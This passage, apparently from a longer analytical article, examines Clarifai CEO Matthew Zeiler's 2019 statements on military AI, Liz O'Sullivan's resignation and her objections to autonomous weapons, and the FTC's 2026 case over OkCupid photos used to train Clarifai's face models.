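Zeiler also told Bloomberg that Clarifai had spent several months developing an ethics department. In January 2019, Liz O'Sullivan, whom the company had picked as an ethics adviser, wrote an open letter to him and the staff asking whether Clarifai would vet how customers used its products. She also asked Zeiler to sign a pledge against lethal autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person approving each strike.

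Metz's New York Times article *Is Ethical Artificial Intelligence Even Possible?* (2019) reports that Zeiler responded at a companywide meeting. He said that internal ethics officers did not suit a company as small as Clarifai, and that its technology would one day contribute to autonomous weapons. Metz's account of the meeting relies on three unnamed people, but Zeiler confirmed the statement about weapons to NPR. That July, he discussed face data and sales to governments in another New York Times article, *Facial Recognition Tech Is Growing Stronger, Thanks to Your Face* (2019).

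The three articles mix quotation and paraphrase, and some of the most striking claims are in the reporters' words.

| Article | Zeiler's own words | The reporter's paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Metz, March 2019 | AI is "an essential tool in helping weapons become more accurate" | Autonomous weapons will save lives because they will be more accurate than weapons that people control |
| NPR, 2019 | "I do think it will make its way into autonomous weapons" | Countries like China are already doing this, and the US needs to step up |
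| The New York Times, July 2019 | "There has to be some level of trust with tech companies like Clarifai" | Clarifai would sell facial recognition to foreign governments, militaries and police in the right circumstances; blanket restrictions on sales to entire countries make no sense |

The sentence that Metz quotes would be just as true of a guided missile fired by a person. The stronger claim, that autonomous weapons would outperform human-controlled ones, appears only in the paraphrase. Zeiler's words to NPR are better evidence of his view. He said Clarifai would not build "missiles, or any kind of stuff like that", but that its technology would reach autonomous weapons through partnerships with the Pentagon and other contractors. O'Sullivan later wrote that Zeiler had announced he was "totally willing" to sell autonomous weapons technology to the government. Zeiler's own words are milder.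 He predicted that others would put Clarifai's software into such weapons and was prepared to keep supplying it.

In the Times article, Zeiler's remark about trust follows his account of a deal with a large social media company, which he would not name, to train face recognition models on its users' images. He was therefore probably asking the public to trust Clarifai with face data, not defending sales to foreign police.

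The article does not explain what the right circumstances for those sales would be. It also leaves unclear whether the "blanket restrictions" were rules Clarifai might adopt for itself or export limits a government might impose, and only a view on export limits would be a position on public policy.

Clarifai started building a tool to collect face images from Insecam, a website that taps into surveillance cameras without authorization. Zeiler said the company ended the project in 2018, after some employees protested and before it had gathered any images.

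### O'Sullivan's objections and Zeiler's replies

O'Sullivan resigned the day after the staff meeting. She explained why in a March 2019 essay for the ACLU's website, *I Quit My Job to Protest My Company's Work*.

Her argument most damaging to a company like Clarifai is that a tech worker has no way to tell whether Maven only counts things in video, as the Pentagon claimed, or is part of a targeting system. Object recognition is "dual-use", meaning the same software can serve a shop or a drone. In her open letter, which UNC Alumni's *Sounding an Alarm About AI* quotes, she asked whether any private company could know if the military would combine its software with drones that kill without a human decision.

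In his answer to NPR, Zeiler distinguished between building a missile and supplying software useful for one, but acknowledged that he expected the software to end up in weapons anyway. According to Metz, the Pentagon said it had not used Clarifai's AI for offensive purposes. This offers some reassurance about Maven up to 2019, but it doesn't cover later uses.

Zeiler's best argument was that more accurate weapons kill fewer bystanders and friendly troops. He added that the target is often a bridge or a weapons cache with nobody around.

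O'Sullivan replied that recognition software always makes some errors, often more on people with darker skin. Even a correct identification may not be enough, because the best software of the time, she wrote, could detect a person but not whether the enemy had forced that person to help. A soldier can weigh this and answer for the decision afterwards, whereas even the programmers often can't explain a model's result. Zeiler's argument is therefore strong for bridges but much weaker for people, because precision doesn't help if the software chose the wrong target.

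She also argued that autonomous weapons would make governments readier to kill, because they would not have to risk their own soldiers. This could defeat Zeiler's accuracy argument even if he was right about each strike. Suppose an air force carries out 100 strikes a year and 10 percent, or 10 strikes, hit the wrong people. A new system cuts the error rate to 5 percent, but the air force now carries out 300 strikes because they are easier and safer to order, so 15 hit the wrong people. It is unclear whether the number of strikes would rise that much, and Zeiler did not address the question in either interview.

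She also objected that a drone that accepts commands, including a command to shut down, gives hackers a way in. Swarms of drones, she argued, may fight too fast for anyone to follow, so the people who launched them can only work out afterwards what happened. She acknowledged the military argument for autonomy, which is that an enemy can jam a video link and leave the remote pilot useless.

Zeiler and O'Sullivan both accepted that China was already working on autonomous weapons. Zeiler concluded that the US had to do more, while O'Sullivan thought governments should agree on a ban, as they had with chemical and biological weapons. Her comparison has a weakness, since an inspector would probably find it harder to tell whether a drone's software lets it fire by itself than to find a stock of nerve gas.

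O'Sullivan also thought the existing rules were stricter than they were. She wrote that Defense Department policy required a "human in the loop" for every decision to kill but had a loophole. The policy wording that NPR quotes requires only "appropriate levels of human judgment", which leaves much more room for autonomy. If anything, this strengthens her case that the policy was not enough.

### Statements on regulation

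Other executives were asking for regulation by early 2019. Brad Smith, then Microsoft's president and chief legal officer, told a Times conference that "law is needed" to prevent a commercial race to the bottom, and Amazon and Microsoft had both called for government regulation of facial recognition. Metz reports this in the same article as Zeiler's defense of military AI but doesn't say whether Zeiler agreed.

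The sentence "Regulation slows progress" in the article comes from the employees' open letter and is not a statement of Clarifai's position. The employees were unsure whether regulation was the answer and wanted Clarifai to define its own ethics first. After Zeiler turned down that idea, O'Sullivan, who had written the letter, called for a government ban on autonomous weapons.

Zeiler's 2018 post and 2019 interviews came before the main federal AI policies of the following years: President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, President Trump's 2025 orders and the July 2025 AI Action Plan. Zeiler also took no position in them on a federal limit on facial recognition. It is unclear whether Clarifai later commented on any of these, for example in a submission to an agency's public docket, or what its position on them is.

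### The OkCupid photos

Clarifai's best-documented dispute over data began with its early work on faces. Zeiler told The New York Times in July 2019 that Clarifai had built a face database with images from the dating site OkCupid and used them for a service that identifies a person's age, sex and race. He said Clarifai had access to the photos because some of OkCupid's founders had invested in the company. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal law against deceptive business practices, opened an investigation after the article appeared.

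The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (March 2026) alleges that Clarifai's chief executive, Zeiler, emailed one of OkCupid's founders in September 2014 to ask for large sets of user photos. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) quotes the email, in which Zeiler wrote that OkCupid "must have a HUGE amount of awesome data for this". According to the complaint, OkCupid's owner, Humor Rainbow, gave Clarifai access to nearly three million photos, along with the users' demographic and location data. The complaint also alleges that Clarifai paid nothing and that no formal agreement restricted how it could use the material.

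OkCupid had promised users that it would share their information only with certain recipients, such as service providers and business partners, or after giving users a chance to opt out. The FTC alleged that Clarifai was not such a recipient and that users had no chance to opt out. It also alleged that OkCupid and its affiliate Match concealed the transfer for years, and that OkCupid denied having released users' information when they asked. The complaint supports what Zeiler had told the Times on this point.

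The FTC announced the complaint and a settlement with OkCupid and Match at the same time. The proposed *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) would forbid the companies to misrepresent how they handle personal data, and it would last 20 years. The companies neither admit nor deny the allegations. The order contains no fine, because the FTC has no power to impose one for these violations, and it does not require anyone to delete the photos or the models that Clarifai trained on them.

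The FTC did not accuse Clarifai, the company that received the data, of wrongdoing. This may be because its case rested on promises that OkCupid had made to its own users. Jordan Stein, an OkCupid user, sued Clarifai under Illinois privacy law in 2020. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2021 because Stein had not sufficiently alleged that Clarifai targeted Illinois, according to *Class Action Claims Clarifai ‘Harvested,’ Built Database of OKCupid Users’ Profile Pictures*. The ruling concerned the court's jurisdiction, not whether Clarifai had broken the law. Stein sued again in Delaware a year later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clarifai Accused of Scraping Biometric Data from OKCupid Photos* (2022). The outcome of the second suit has yet to be established.

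Clarifai certified to the FTC on April 7, 2026 that it had deleted the data, according to a document that Reuters saw. The office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, said Clarifai told it on April 16 that the company had also deleted any models trained on the data and had never shared the data with third parties. Trahan called the confirmation "a step in the right direction" but said the FTC should not have settled for less in the first place. Clarifai did not answer Reuters' questions about how many models it had deleted or how long they had been in use.

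Neither statement looks like lobbying as Reuters describes it. Trahan and her staff are covered officials, but Clarifai was telling them that certain files no longer existed, not asking them to act on a bill or a federal policy. If Clarifai had also urged Trahan to vote against a privacy bill, that part of the conversation would have been a lobbying contact.

The episode is better evidence of how Clarifai handled data than of what rules it wanted. In 2014 it took millions of people's photos without a contract. In 2019 Zeiler defended his separate deal with the social media company by saying that company's terms of service allowed the sharing, so he was apparently content to rely on another company's terms. In 2026 Clarifai deleted the OkCupid data although the settlement did not require it to. It might have done so because it supports stricter privacy rules, because it hopes to prevent them,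 or to end a dispute over photos it had held for more than eleven years. In its reported statements, Clarifai doesn't say whether the law should require people's consent before a company trains AI on their faces.
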